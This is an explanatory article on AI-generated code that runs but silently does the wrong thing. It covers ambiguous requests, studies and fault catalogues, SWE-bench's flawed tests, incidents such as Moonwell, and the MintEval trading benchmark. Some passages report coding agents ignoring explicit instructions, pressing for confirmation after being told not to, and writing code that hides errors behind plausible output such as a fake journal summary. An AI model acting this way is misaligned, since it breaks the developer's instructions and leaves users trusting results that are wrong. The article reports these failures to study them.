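# Generated code that runs and looks right but does not do what was asked

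## Code that runs, code that passes, and code that does what was asked

A language model can write a program from a request in ordinary English. It may return a single function in a chat window, or it may work as a coding agent, reading a project's files, running commands and editing code over many steps. Most of the code runs. Some of it fails silently, meaning that it runs and produces sensible-looking output but does not do what the user asked. In a loud failure, which anyone can see, the program fails to compile, crashes or runs out of time.

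Silent failures are much older than language models, since programmers have always misunderstood the people they work for. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". Lahiri argues that generated code widens this gap because models produce code faster than people can examine it, and because the code is plausible by construction, meaning that it reads well and compiles whether or not it is right. The extreme case is "vibe coding", the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's name for describing a program in words and accepting the generated code with little or no review.

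The request is what the user wrote or said, while the intent is everything the user wanted the program to do, including what the request left out. A model receives the request, along with any surrounding files and conversation, and has to infer the rest of the intent.

### Four standards

People who say that a program "works" may mean any of four things. The weakest is that the code runs. A stronger claim is that it passes its tests, which are short pieces of code that give the program an input and compare the result with an expected answer. The third claim, usually stronger still, is that the code meets its specification, an explicit statement of required behaviour, in words, tests or logic, that the code can be checked against. If the tests are the only specification, the second and third claims are the same. The last claim is that the code fulfils the intent behind the request.

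A shop owner asks for "10% off orders over $100". Program A gives the discount when the goods cost more than $100 (`if goods > 100`). Program B gives it when goods and shipping together cost more than $100 (`if goods + shipping > 100`). Both take the 10% off the whole bill.

| Goods | Shipping | Bill under A | Bill under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | free | $50 | $50 |
| $120 | free | $108 | $108 |
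| $200 | free | $180 | $180 |
| $95 | $10 | $105 | $94.50 |

Anyone who tries the programs on a few orders with free shipping will see identical bills. With shipping at $10, the two disagree only on goods priced above $90 and up to $100. On those orders at least one of them charges the wrong amount, and nobody can tell which from the code. An owner who wants customers to buy more probably means A, while one who thinks of an order as the total on the receipt means B. Other readings are possible too. If the threshold counts shipping but the discount applies only to the goods, the $95 order should cost $95.50, which neither program produces.

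In the same shop, each standard can be met while the next one fails. A program that charges 10% of the price, instead of taking 10% off, runs without an error and bills $12 for a $120 order. Any test on that order catches the mistake. If `>` is changed to `>=` in Program A, the three orders with free shipping still come out at $50, $108 and $180, so tests based on them pass. But an order of exactly $100 now costs $90, although the owner said the discount was for orders "over" $100. Finally, if a developer writes the rule down as "the goods must cost more than $100", Program A meets that specification, but it is still the wrong program if the owner meant the total. A mathematical proof would not help, because, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* argues, a proof establishes only that code conforms to its specification.

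Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* describes a real case of generated code that ran but was useless. The security firm publishes Vendetect, a tool that looks for code copied from one project into another. A developer who suspected such copying ran the tool, got a crash, and turned to Anthropic's model Claude for help. Claude attributed the crash to a recursive function (one that calls itself), rewrote it, and submitted the change with a detailed explanation. The change stopped the crash, but the tool now reported nothing at all, and its tests failed. The original function had no bug. The crash came from two files in the developer's project whose names differed only in capitalisation, which the file system on a Mac treats as the same name by default. An empty report from a plagiarism detector looks like a clean result, so without the tests, the developer might well have concluded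 that nobody had copied anything.

### Four causes

The discount example also shows where silent failures come from. The model may misread the request, for example by taking off $10 instead of 10%. The request may be ambiguous, with two or more reasonable readings in context that lead to different programs, as with A and B. The model may read the request correctly but implement it wrongly, as with the `>=` above. Or the code may breach a requirement that nobody stated. The owner never mentioned gift cards, but will be unhappy with a program that sells a $200 gift card for $180, even though it follows the request exactly.

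Ambiguity and unstated requirements are not sharply distinct. A careful reader could notice that an ambiguous request has more than one meaning and ask which was intended, but a request with an unstated requirement looks complete. Even a request written as code can leave a requirement unstated. Trail of Bits gave Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 a tiny C function that adds 1 to an integer and asked them to translate it into Python. All three returned the obvious translation. But in C the result is undefined if it is too large for the integer's type, while in Python the integer keeps growing. Whether the difference matters depends on what the C programmer was relying on, which the C code doesn't show.

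It is hard to establish how often each cause occurs in practice, because failures that nobody notices go unrecorded. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers failures that developers did notice. It draws on 20,574 real sessions with coding agents, from which it extracted 16,118 episodes where a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A model labelled the episodes, and on a sample of 100 it agreed with human experts 84% of the time about the form of the failure. The largest group, 38% of episodes, involved broken explicit instructions, while 27% involved a wrong interpretation of the request and 18% involved faulty code. An episode could have more than one label. Some of the broken instructions concerned the agent's conduct, such as asking for confirmation after the developer had ruled that out, and did not affect what the program did.

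Requests that left out a detail that mattered led to 44% of the wrong interpretations. In one example, an agent took "pagination" to mean an endlessly scrolling list, but the developer wanted to move from page to page. Tang and colleagues class this as misread intent. One could equally call it an ambiguous request, and the label affects whether one blames the agent or the developer.

Implementation errors are easier to isolate when a model writes out its reasoning before its code. In *Are They All Good?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the reasoning with the code for three models from the winter of 2024–25. Where the reasoning was correct, 18.5% of the code still contained errors, mainly because it departed from the steps the model had laid out. The models are old enough that this rate is out of date, but the result shows that a model can reason correctly about a request and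 still get the program wrong. Among 813 programs that failed their tests, the researchers traced 53.6% of the problems in the reasoning to the input (unclear details, missing context) and 40.1% to the model's misunderstanding or bad planning.

In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) tested whether generated code meets unstated requirements. They took 49 short programming problems, deleted some of the requirements from each description, and kept the deleted ones as hidden tests. The models saw the shortened description and one visible test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the visible test 94.3% of the time, but averaged across problems, 54.5% of its passing solutions broke at least one hidden requirement. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 92.7% and 63.5%. One problem is to return the unique elements of a list, and the deleted requirement is that the result be sorted. The visible test uses a list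 already in order, [-2, 4, 4, 6, 6]. Every passing solution from both models failed when the input was out of order.

Those percentages are not a failure rate for real work, because one person decided what counted as the intent and some of the deleted rules are arbitrary. For instance, a function that swaps upper and lower case has to reverse any string that contains no letters, which no competent programmer would guess. The pattern across repeated attempts is more informative. Haing and colleagues drew five solutions per problem, and on 45 of 47 problems, either all of Sonnet 4.6's passing solutions met the hidden requirements or none did. Asking the same model again would therefore probably not have shown a user that the first answer had missed a requirement.

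The definition of a silent failure depends only on the outcome, not on any of these causes. A program that runs, gives plausible output and does not do what the user asked is a silent failure, whether the model misread the request or wrote code that only returns the expected answers to the visible tests. Each study sets its own threshold for how far off the output has to be. Zhang and colleagues found faulty reasoning behind 11.9% of the correct programs, but those programs are not failures.

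### Why tests only sample

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) calculated how long it would take to test a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers on every possible pair of inputs. There are 2^54 pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testers therefore try a sample, which can miss whole classes of critical inputs. This reasoning led to Dijkstra's often-quoted remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

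The remark has exceptions. If a program has few enough possible inputs, one can try them all, and the discount program is close to that. Goods up to $1,000 and shipping up to $50, in whole cents, make about 500 million combinations, which a modern computer could run through in minutes. Doing so would still not show whether A or B is right, because each test needs an expected answer. For goods of $95 with $10 shipping, somebody has to know whether that answer is $105 or $94.50.

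Researchers often take the expected answers from a reference program that they treat as correct, and compare the generated code against it. This makes it easy to test many inputs, but it also commits them to one interpretation of the request in advance. With B as the reference, A fails, but the failure shows only that the two programs differ, not which one the owner wanted.

The other source of expected answers is the user. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs that make them produce different results, and asks the user whether a proposed result is right. In a trial with 15 professional developers, participants judged generated code correctly about twice as often with the system as without it. The trial was small and used benchmark problems, but the principle fits the shop well, where it would be very useful to ask about the $95 order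 but not about a $120 order with free shipping.

### SWE-bench

Much of the evidence on coding agents comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023), a benchmark built from real software projects. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are edits proposed for inclusion in a project, from 12 popular Python projects. They kept 2,294 that had resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and had changed the project's tests. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the human fix, and has to produce a patch, meaning a set of edits to that code, without seeing the tests. The patch counts as a solution only if it passes every test in two groups: those that failed before the human fix and passed after it, and those that passed both before and after, which check that the patch has broken nothing else.

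A SWE-bench score is thus a rate of passing tests, and each issue's tests were written to check one particular fix. The tests can be too weak to catch wrong patches, and they can also reject code that does what was asked. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the example of an issue in the code checker Pylint, where a user wants type information to appear in a diagram. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch can do everything the user asked for and still fail because its function has a different name.

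OpenAI had already tried to weed out such tasks. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that 93 developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks and flagged 38.3% for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI selected 500 of the remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified. It later re-examined 138 of those 500 that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that models had memorised some of the fixes. In February 2026 it stopped reporting the score and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. It dropped that recommendation in July, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the successor's tasks were broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI published neither audit's labels for individual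 tasks, so outsiders cannot recompute scores on the sound ones.

OpenAI says the flaws arose because contributors wrote these issues, patches and tests for one another, often over a long exchange of comments. For example, one SWE-bench test requires an exact warning message that came out of a discussion of the pull request, which is not included in the model's input.

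## Faults that developers found in generated code and repaired

Developers often complain in writing about faults they find in generated code, either in the note that goes with the repair or in their next message to the model. For *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues collected both kinds of complaint from public software projects, interviewed 20 people who program with AI tools, and sorted the faults into 87 types. These faults come from people's own work, unlike the failures counted in SWE-bench.

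### How the researchers found the faults

On GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, every saved change (a "commit") carries a short message. The researchers searched public commits from January 2022 to October 2025 for messages that contained, close together, a word for repairing, a word for a problem, a phrase such as "caused by" and the name of one of 17 AI tools. "Fixed bug introduced by Copilot" is a match. The search returned 914 commits, of which 131 were no longer accessible, 68 were duplicates and 485 were false positives, such as repairs of problems that an AI tool had reported rather than caused. A message like "fix bugs by Cursor" could mean that the tool caused the bugs or that it reported them, so the researchers kept such a commit only if the project's history showed that the tool was the cause. After these exclusions, 230 commits remained.

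The conversations were ChatGPT sessions that developers had linked to from GitHub. The researchers kept 299 of the 6,491 conversations, selecting those that contained code, had 2 to 19 exchanges (a message and its reply), and included an apology or concession from the model, such as "You're right!". They read 1,863 exchanges in these conversations and found 453 that dealt with a visible fault in the code the model had just written. The interviews with 17 practitioners and three researchers supplied another 185 passages about faults.

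The commits produced 51 types, the conversations 25 more and the interviews another 11. New types became steadily rarer, from one per 6 commits in the first 100 to one per 88 exchanges among the last, so the list probably covers most of what developers complain about. The labels are less reliable, because the two people who independently labelled each commit chose exactly the same labels only 40% of the time, and the same broad category 65% of the time, before they settled their differences.

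### What was wrong with the code

The largest of the eight broad categories is functional correctness, meaning that the code does the wrong thing. It accounts for 38.8% of the instances and 27 of the 87 types. About a quarter of the instances are faults that stop a program from building or running, such as calls to functions that don't exist, and 11.8% concern code that is duplicated or hard to maintain. The main groups of functional faults are these:

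| Functional fault | Commits | Exchanges | Interview passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishandled data, including invented values | 26 | 47 | 4 |
| Wrong library function, or wrong values passed to it | 24 | 40 | 9 |
| Unsuitable algorithm | 7 | 54 | 10 |
| Faulty conditions and missed cases | 27 | 30 | 8 |
| Missing or deleted features | 10 | 29 | 10 |

Not all functional faults fail silently. In one commit, Copilot updated a script that installs OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It correctly changed the version number from 3.5.1 to 3.5.2, but it made up a new value for `OPENSSL_SHA256`, the constant that holds the checksum, a kind of fingerprint, of the file to be downloaded. A checksum can't be worked out from a version number. The script would have downloaded the right file and rejected it because the checksums didn't match. The fault would have been noticeable only because the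 script makes this check.

A developer who repaired a polling application wrote, "Was sorting poll options alphabetically for no reason." Sorting would turn the options "low", "medium" and "high" into "high", "low" and "medium". People could still vote for every option, so only somebody who remembers the intended order would notice. Whether a list should be sorted depends on what it is for, and in Haing and colleagues' experiment the fault was the opposite, lists left unsorted.

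In one of the conversations, the user wanted a program to react to the Caps Lock key. The generated code called `keyboard.is_pressed(20)`, which ran but checked the T key, because this library numbers keys by their position on the keyboard. The line looks right because the function accepts a number and reports whether that key is down, and 20 stands for Caps Lock in Windows' own numbering. This is an implementation error, since the model interpreted the request correctly.

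Wrong function names can be just as hard to spot. In Microsoft's TypeAgent project, Copilot wrote a call to `selectRelevantChunks()` instead of `selectChunks()`. Both functions exist, and the developer at first mistook the error for a data type mismatch. In the message on the eventual fix, the developer blamed Copilot "and my poor review skills".

Tufano and colleagues have no single category for departures from the request. The closest is missing or deleted features, which had about 50 instances and which half of the interviewees had experienced. In one conversation, a developer working in F# asked for a method called `Yield` that would fill in sensible default values, and the model added it. The developer then asked it to extend the code to more types of data. The new version handled them but no longer had the `Yield` methods ("You left out all the Yield methods"), which someone who tested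 only the latest request would have missed.

The researchers also recorded the cause of each fault where they could identify it. They attributed 116 cases to the model, including 28 in which it lost track of a long conversation, 27 in which it invented library functions and 24 in which it ignored an instruction. They attributed another 70, more than a third of the explained faults, to the user's request. Of these requests, 43 had incomplete requirements, 24 were ambiguous and 3 contained wrong instructions. All 20 interviewees said some of their problems came from their own prompts.

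The table also shows that the frequency of a fault depends on the source of the data. Unsuitable algorithms appear in 54 of the 453 faulty exchanges but in only 7 of the 230 commits. The researchers attribute this to developers rarely committing code whose whole approach is visibly wrong. One user, for example, wanted a program to restore the marks that show which syllable is stressed. The generated code treated the mark as punctuation and split the word in two. When the user complained, the model repeatedly adjusted the spacing and the word matching but never removed the split. If a user gives up at that point, there is no repair to appear among the commits.

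### Earlier catalogues and stronger models

For older catalogues, researchers instead gave models a set of programming problems, collected the programs that failed the tests and worked out what was wrong with them. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2024) examined 333 failed programs from CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex, which powered the first version of GitHub Copilot. The problems were functions taken from real Python projects.

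The most common of their ten patterns was "misinterpretation", at 20.77%. They describe this as a share of the programs, but it must be a share of the labels, because the ten shares add up to 100% even though more than a third of the programs had two or more labels. The pattern affected roughly three programs in ten. In one case, PanGu-Coder was asked to write a number using a given set of symbols. Its whole answer was `return alphabet[number]`, which looks up a single symbol. With the ten ordinary digits, this gives the right result for 7 but crashes on 12.

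For one task, every failed program was labeled a misinterpretation because the description did not match what the tests required, not because the models had misinterpreted it. Each model still produced at least one program that passed.

Another 8.15% of the labels were for code that did something nobody had requested. For example, one task asked Codex to return a program's command-line flags as a single string, separated by spaces. Codex collected the flags correctly but ended with `return " ".join(sorted(flags))`. The task called for `join`, but `sorted` puts the flags in alphabetical order, and the tests expected the original order. The polling application had the same mistake. Codex was the strongest of the three models, and these additions made up a larger share of its labels (11.76%) than of the other models'. It also had the largest share of missed special cases (23.53%) and the smallest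 share of misinterpretations (15.03%).

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, compared six models on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. Of the 557 wrong solutions they labelled, InCoder, a small model from 2022, produced 144 and GPT-4 produced 18. For the four weaker models, between 7% and 25% of the wrong solutions were meaningless code, such as a function that does nothing. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced none. GPT-4's mistakes could be very small. Asked to count sentences beginning with the word "I", it wrote code that checked for the letter, so "It is raining" would count.

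Nineteen of the 557 wrong solutions had passed every test, and the researchers found them only by reading the code. One was GPT-3.5's function for converting a number to another base, which passed because HumanEval had no test for 0. Its loop runs only while the number is greater than zero, so for an input of 0 the function returns an empty string instead of "0".

The weaker models' nonsense was easy to spot, and so are syntax errors and crashes. Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models*, separated these from code that ran and returned a wrong answer. Their results for four of seven models on HumanEval+, a version of the benchmark with more tests, were:

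| Model | Passed | Syntax error | Runtime error | Ran, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64.6% | 3.0% | 11.6% | 20.7% |
| GPT-4 | 85.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 13.4% |
| Claude 3 | 79.3% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 19.5% |
| Phi-3 | 67.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 31.1% |

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, wrong answers fell by about a third while syntax and runtime errors almost disappeared, so the share of failures in which the code ran but gave a wrong answer rose from 59% to 92%. Model strength doesn't fully explain this, since Phi-3, a small model that failed a third of the problems, also produced hardly any syntax or runtime errors. For GPT-4's users, running without errors was a much weaker sign that code was right, because nearly all the wrong code ran too.

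These models are all obsolete, and short self-contained problems leave out much of what goes wrong in real projects. According to Tufano and colleagues, 50 of the 87 types appear in none of five earlier catalogues, including these three. Invented values, like the OpenSSL checksum, are one of the missing types.

Researchers at Columbia DAPLab informally described failures in newer tools after building more than 15 applications with five coding agents, including Claude, Cursor and Replit, in tests up to November 2025. They grouped hundreds of failures into nine patterns but did not publish a count for each, so the frequency of each pattern is unknown. In one pattern, the code runs but gets a business rule wrong. In their example, the rule is 10% off orders over $40, but the agent's code takes 10% off each item that costs more than $40. A single $50 item costs $45 either way, but three $15 items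 should cost $40.50 and the customer pays $45.

Another of their patterns is code that catches an error and carries on, which the agents often wrote. This keeps the application from crashing but hides the problem from the user. In a journal application, a button was supposed to produce an AI summary of the day's entry. The agent had put a placeholder where the access key for the AI service belonged, so every request failed. The user saw a stock sentence beginning "Today was a good day", which they could easily have taken for the summary.

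### Incidents in live systems

Few public reports of failures in live systems identify both the fault and the model's part in it. The security writer Schneier (2025) relays one that does in *LLM Coding Integrity Breach*. While refactoring a program (reorganising its code without changing what it does), a model moved a block of code to another file and changed `break` to `continue`. Inside a loop, `break` ends the loop and `continue` starts the next round. The original code logged an error and stopped, but the new version logged the error and tried again, hitting the same error repeatedly until the system crashed. The two versions behaved identically when no error occurred.

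A better-known but much less clear case involves Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service. In February 2026, it priced a token called cbETH at $1.12 instead of about $2,200. One cbETH is worth about 1.12 ether, another cryptocurrency, but the software failed to multiply that number by ether's price in dollars. As a result, automated traders could seize borrowers' tokens for almost nothing, and Moonwell was left with $1.78 million in unpaid loans. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* traces the error to a pull request that named Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author.

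That line shows that the model worked on the change, but not that it wrote the fault. Rekt's anonymous article *Moonwell* blames the model, although the missing multiplication is not among the edits the article lists as credited to Claude. One of those edits is a check that prices are greater than zero, which $1.12 passes. Human reviewers and GitHub's Copilot looked at the pull request and missed the error.

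Fortune (2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal Amazon document, written for a meeting, listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon disputed this, saying that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. It said that in that incident an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

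### Why the catalogues give no failure rate

The catalogue of 230 commits by Tufano and colleagues cannot show how often generated code is faulty. A silent failure enters it only if somebody notices the failure, traces it to generated code, repairs it and names the AI tool in the commit message. If a developer corrects a shop's discount rule and writes only "fix discount threshold", the catalogue omits the repair. The total number of generated changes is also unknown, so the commits cannot be converted into a rate. To measure one, researchers would have to check every program in a set of generated programs, including those that nobody complained about.

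The shares within the catalogue are uncertain for the same reason. A program that won't start is easy to notice, which should inflate the share of loud failures, but developers may also fix such faults on the spot and never mention them. Silent failures are missed when nobody checks the output closely enough, and 19 of the 20 interviewees spoke of subtle bugs that are hard to spot by reading the code. To test their filter, the researchers read 30 conversations in which the model had not apologised and found faults in two, all of types already on the list. This supports the list of types, but the check would probably have missed any fault that neither the user nor the model mentioned.

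Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, tried to avoid relying on developers to say which code was generated. They took a collection of known bugs and used software that estimates whether a model wrote a piece of code. It flagged 10.79% of the bugs from a US government database of security vulnerabilities and 5.56% of those from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for crashes by feeding programs random input. Neither source is likely to include programs that run normally but do the wrong thing. The researchers also had no code of known origin to check the detector against, and there is reason to doubt its accuracy, because in eight active projects it showed the share of model-written code falling between 2021 and 2025, when developers took up these tools in large numbers. Even a perfect detector would have measured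 only the share of known bugs that came from models, not the share of generated code that is wrong.

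## Trading programs that run but trade differently from the instruction

Wang, Wang and He (2026), in *MintEval*, measured how often trading programs fail silently, a rate the catalogues could not give. These programs decide from past prices when to buy and sell. A trader normally tests such a program in a backtest, a simulation on historical prices, before risking money. The backtest produces a chart of gains and losses whether or not the program follows the trader's rules. The researchers therefore started with reference programs, had a model describe each one in traders' language, asked other models to write programs from the descriptions, and compared their trades with those of the reference programs.

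### How the comparison works

A generator assembles each reference program from 20 building blocks: six signals for entering a trade, two filters, three rules for trade size and nine for managing risk. The researchers drew 15,000 random combinations, discarded those that hardly traded or lost half their money almost at once, and selected 800 of the rest. The combinations were new, so no model could have memorised them the way models had memorised some SWE-bench fixes.

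A language model then rewrote each program as a slang-filled message of 40 to 120 words, like one a trader might send to a programmer. A simple message might ask for a program that buys when the price breaks above its recent high, sells if it falls 2% below the entry price, and waits eight bars (15-minute trading intervals) after each exit. Software checked that each message contained every number in the program and nothing that looked like code. Another model recovered the building blocks from 780 of the 800 messages and gave no usable reading of the other 20.

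The model under test gets the message and a document of conventions, such as that the entry price is the closing price of the bar that gave the signal. It writes a function that the simulator calls at the end of every bar. The function returns a target position, from -1 (a full bet on a fall) to 1 (a full bet on a rise), and can also set price levels for exiting during the next bar. The generated program and the reference program trade bitcoin over the same two years, with the same fees. The simulator reveals prices one bar at a time and stops any program that tries to read a future price.

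The main score, ActionMatch, is the share of active bars on which the two programs target the same position. A bar is active if at least one program holds or targets a position. Suppose that in a stretch of 1,000 bars the reference program holds bitcoin for 60, and the generated program buys at the same time but sells after 40. They agree on 98% of all bars, but ActionMatch is 40 out of 60, or 0.67. If idle bars counted, a program that never traded would score 94%.

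The researchers count a run as a silent failure if the program runs but its ActionMatch is below 0.9, a threshold they call a convention. GPT-5.4-mini failed silently on 72.9% of all 800 tasks, but the figure would be 65.5% with a threshold of 0.8 and 84.0% with one of 0.99. Programs that crash, take too long or look ahead at future data are loud failures and get no ActionMatch.

To separate misreadings from implementation errors, the researchers ran a second version of the test in which the model also gets a menu of the building blocks and must state which blocks and values the message describes. SpecMatch measures how much of that statement is right. If the statement is entirely right and the trades still differ, the model identified the correct rules but wrote code that does something else.

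### Results

The budget allowed one frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on 200 of the tasks and without the menu. The results for those 200 tasks were:

| Model | Ran | Exactly the same trades | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 57.5% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 8.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku | 95.5% | 4.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 63.5% | 0.5% | 61.5% |
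| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 33.0% | 0.0% | 33.0% |

The remaining 15% of Opus 5.5's programs differed from the reference somewhere but stayed at or above the threshold. None of its programs failed loudly. The smallest model had a lower rate of silent failure than GPT-5.4-mini only because two thirds of its programs didn't run. Every one that did run failed silently. The researchers also reran programs that had failed only because they saved a type of value that the rules forbid. On the 800 tasks, this raised the share of Qwen 32B's programs that ran from 60.1% to 70.6%, but the model's average ActionMatch stayed at 0.17. Most of the programs that now ran failed silently instead of loudly.

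With the menu, GPT-5.4-mini, Haiku and Qwen 32B each had an average SpecMatch of about 94%. Together they produced 1,767 programs that ran and came with an entirely correct statement of the rules, but 79.2% of these still failed silently. The rate was 66.6% for GPT-5.4-mini, 79.1% for Haiku and 93.4% for Qwen 32B. The menu hardly improved the trading. GPT-5.4-mini's average ActionMatch rose from 0.544 to 0.582.

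This is stronger evidence of implementation errors than the hand-sorted faults in the earlier catalogues, because each model recorded its reading of the instruction. But the 79.2% does not cover Opus 5.5, which the researchers did not test with the menu. It is also an upper limit on implementation errors, since a model can choose the right rule from a menu and still misunderstand a detail, such as which bar a waiting period starts from. The figure is not typical of other programming either. In *MintEval* one wrong line can spoil thousands of later decisions, whereas in *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark of agents building new software for clients, 86.3% to 91.3% of the matching tests passed when the agent had explained the requirement correctly.

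### A stop that follows the price down

One fault that Wang, Wang and He found concerns the stop, the price at which a program exits a losing trade. The instruction places the stop a certain distance from the entry price. The faulty program measures that distance from the latest closing price instead, so the stop moves at every bar.

Suppose the program buys at 100 and should sell if the price falls to 98, 2% below the purchase price. For simplicity, both the correct program and the faulty one look only at closing prices, and the faulty one uses the stop it set at the previous close.

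| Close | Correct stop | Correct program | Faulty stop | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | | buys | | buys |
| 99 | 98 | holds | 98.00 | holds |
| 98.2 | 98 | holds | 97.02 | holds |
| 97.5 | 98 | sells | 96.24 | holds |
| 96.5 | | is out | 95.55 | holds |

The correct program sells at 97.5. The faulty one never sells, because its stop falls as fast as the price does. It would sell only if the price fell 2% between one close and the next, which in this test means within 15 minutes. After twenty successive falls of 1%, the trader would be down 18% and still hold the position.

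The difference in the code can be as small as `entry * 0.98` against `close * 0.98`, and both look like a 2% stop. The second also resembles a trailing stop, a common order that moves with the price, but only in one direction. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's bulletin *Stop, Stop-Limit, and Trailing Stop Orders* gives the example of a trailing stop set $1 below a rising share price. When the price peaks at $24 and turns down, the stop stays at $23. The faulty program would lower it to $22.50 as soon as the price reached $23.50. For the prices in the table, a real trailing stop of 2% would stay at 98 and sell at 97.5, just as the fixed stop does, so reading the instruction as a trailing stop doesn't justify the faulty program.

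A trader could easily miss this because the correct and faulty programs behave identically as long as the price rises. If the price falls to 96.5 and then recovers to 103, the faulty program gains 3% while the correct one loses 2.5%. The researchers therefore compare positions first, and when they compare returns, they ignore which program earned more. GPT-5.4-mini's final return typically differed from the reference program's by 4.4% of the starting money.

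### Values the program has to remember

The simulator calls the generated function at every bar and passes it the current prices, but not the entry price. The program has to save the entry price when a trade opens, keep it unchanged until the trade closes, and replace it when the next trade opens. Programmers call such saved values state. Other examples are a stop that may only move up and a count of the bars since the last exit. To get the stop right, several parts of the code must handle the saved price consistently, while the latest close is always available and produces no error if the program uses it instead.

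Mistakes with state also affect later trades. Suppose the rules require a pause of eight bars after every exit. The correct program sells at bar 40 and may trade again from bar 48. A faulty one sells at bar 43, has to wait until bar 51 and misses a signal at bar 49 that the correct program acts on. The two programs now hold different positions, although the code for signals and pauses is the same in both. An ActionMatch of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half the program is wrong.

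The researchers tested whether a task is harder when the program must store a value for longer. For each reference program, they measured the longest gap, in bars, between saving a value and reading it, then divided the tasks into five equal groups by that gap. From the group with the shortest gaps to the group with the longest, GPT-5.4-mini's average ActionMatch fell from 0.674 to 0.473, and Haiku's fell from 0.515 to 0.315. The drop was not simply due to more complicated programs, since the gap was almost unrelated to the length of a program's description. A computer stores a number as reliably for 3,000 bars as for three, so the likely reason is that a longer gap gives a faulty line more chances to overwrite the number before the program reads it.

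The evidence is weaker than those averages suggest. When the researchers controlled for the type of rule, the complexity of the code and the number of trades, the effect shrank by about half in the version without the menu and was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). It held up better with the menu. Opus 5.5 showed no decline, with 0.864 in the shortest group and 0.884 in the longest, so how long a value has to last does not explain its failures.

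Some of the faults the researchers found had little to do with memory. One program was supposed to buy when the price closed above the highest point of the preceding bars, but its code included the current bar when searching for that point. A bar can't close above its own high, so the program never bought. Another program, working with 15-minute bars, looked up the hourly price with `htf.close[t // 4]`. At bar 5 this picks the hour that covers bars 4 to 7, which has not finished, so the program reads a closing price from the future. The simulator stopped the program, but a simulator without that safeguard would have reported profits that nobody could earn in real trading. The researchers have not counted how many of the silent failures belong to each type, so the share caused by state is unknown.

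Similar mistakes occur outside trading. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RealEmbedBench*, looked at software for devices, much of which consists of state machines, programs that are always in one of a fixed set of states and switch between them when something happens. In 32% of 50 faulty examples, the generated version checked a condition at the wrong moment. When a timer ran out, one device was supposed to disconnect and, at that point, restore its factory settings if this had been its first connection, or otherwise log a warning. The generated version disconnected first and only then checked whether it had been the first connection. The code included all the required steps, but if disconnecting changes the record of earlier connections, the device will do the wrong thing.

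People made expensive mistakes with state long before models wrote code. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes an order-routing program that counted the shares already traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program without retesting an old, unused function that relied on the count. In August 2012 a faulty update reactivated that function on one of eight servers. With no working count to stop it, the server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

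### How far to trust the figures

A program can differ from the reference because the message was unclear, not because the model made a mistake. The model that checked the messages could see the menu, so its check confirmed that a reader could identify the building blocks, but not that the message specified every detail of their behaviour. During preparation it missed two ambiguities, which the researchers then resolved in the document of conventions. *LLM-FSM* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter check for descriptions of state machines in computer chips. A model rebuilt each machine from its description, and a solver searched for any input sequence on which the original and rebuilt machines behaved differently. If it found one, the researchers discarded the description. Models still struggled with the remaining descriptions, and even the strongest became much less accurate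 as the number of states grew.

The results give a rough check on whether *MintEval*'s messages were clear enough. Opus 5.5 reproduced 115 of the 200 programs exactly, so those 115 messages contained enough information for at least one reader. GPT-5.4-mini reproduced only 17, so it failed on at least 98 of those 115, and unclear wording is a weak explanation for those failures. There is no such evidence for the 55 tasks on which Opus 5.5 failed silently, and the wording may be partly at fault there. However, Opus 5.5 had helped write the reference library and the conventions, so its own habits may have led it to fill gaps in a message correctly more often than another frontier model would.

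Each model had one attempt per task. With 200 tasks, sampling error alone means that Opus 5.5's true rate of silent failure on tasks of this kind could be anywhere from about 21% to 34%. The strategies are random combinations, and the median one lost 35.1% over the two years, mostly through fees. These losses don't affect the comparison, because a program that faithfully implements a losing strategy still gets a perfect score. But real traders may favour simpler or stranger rules, and their messages may be less complete than the test messages, which were written by a model that had to include every number.

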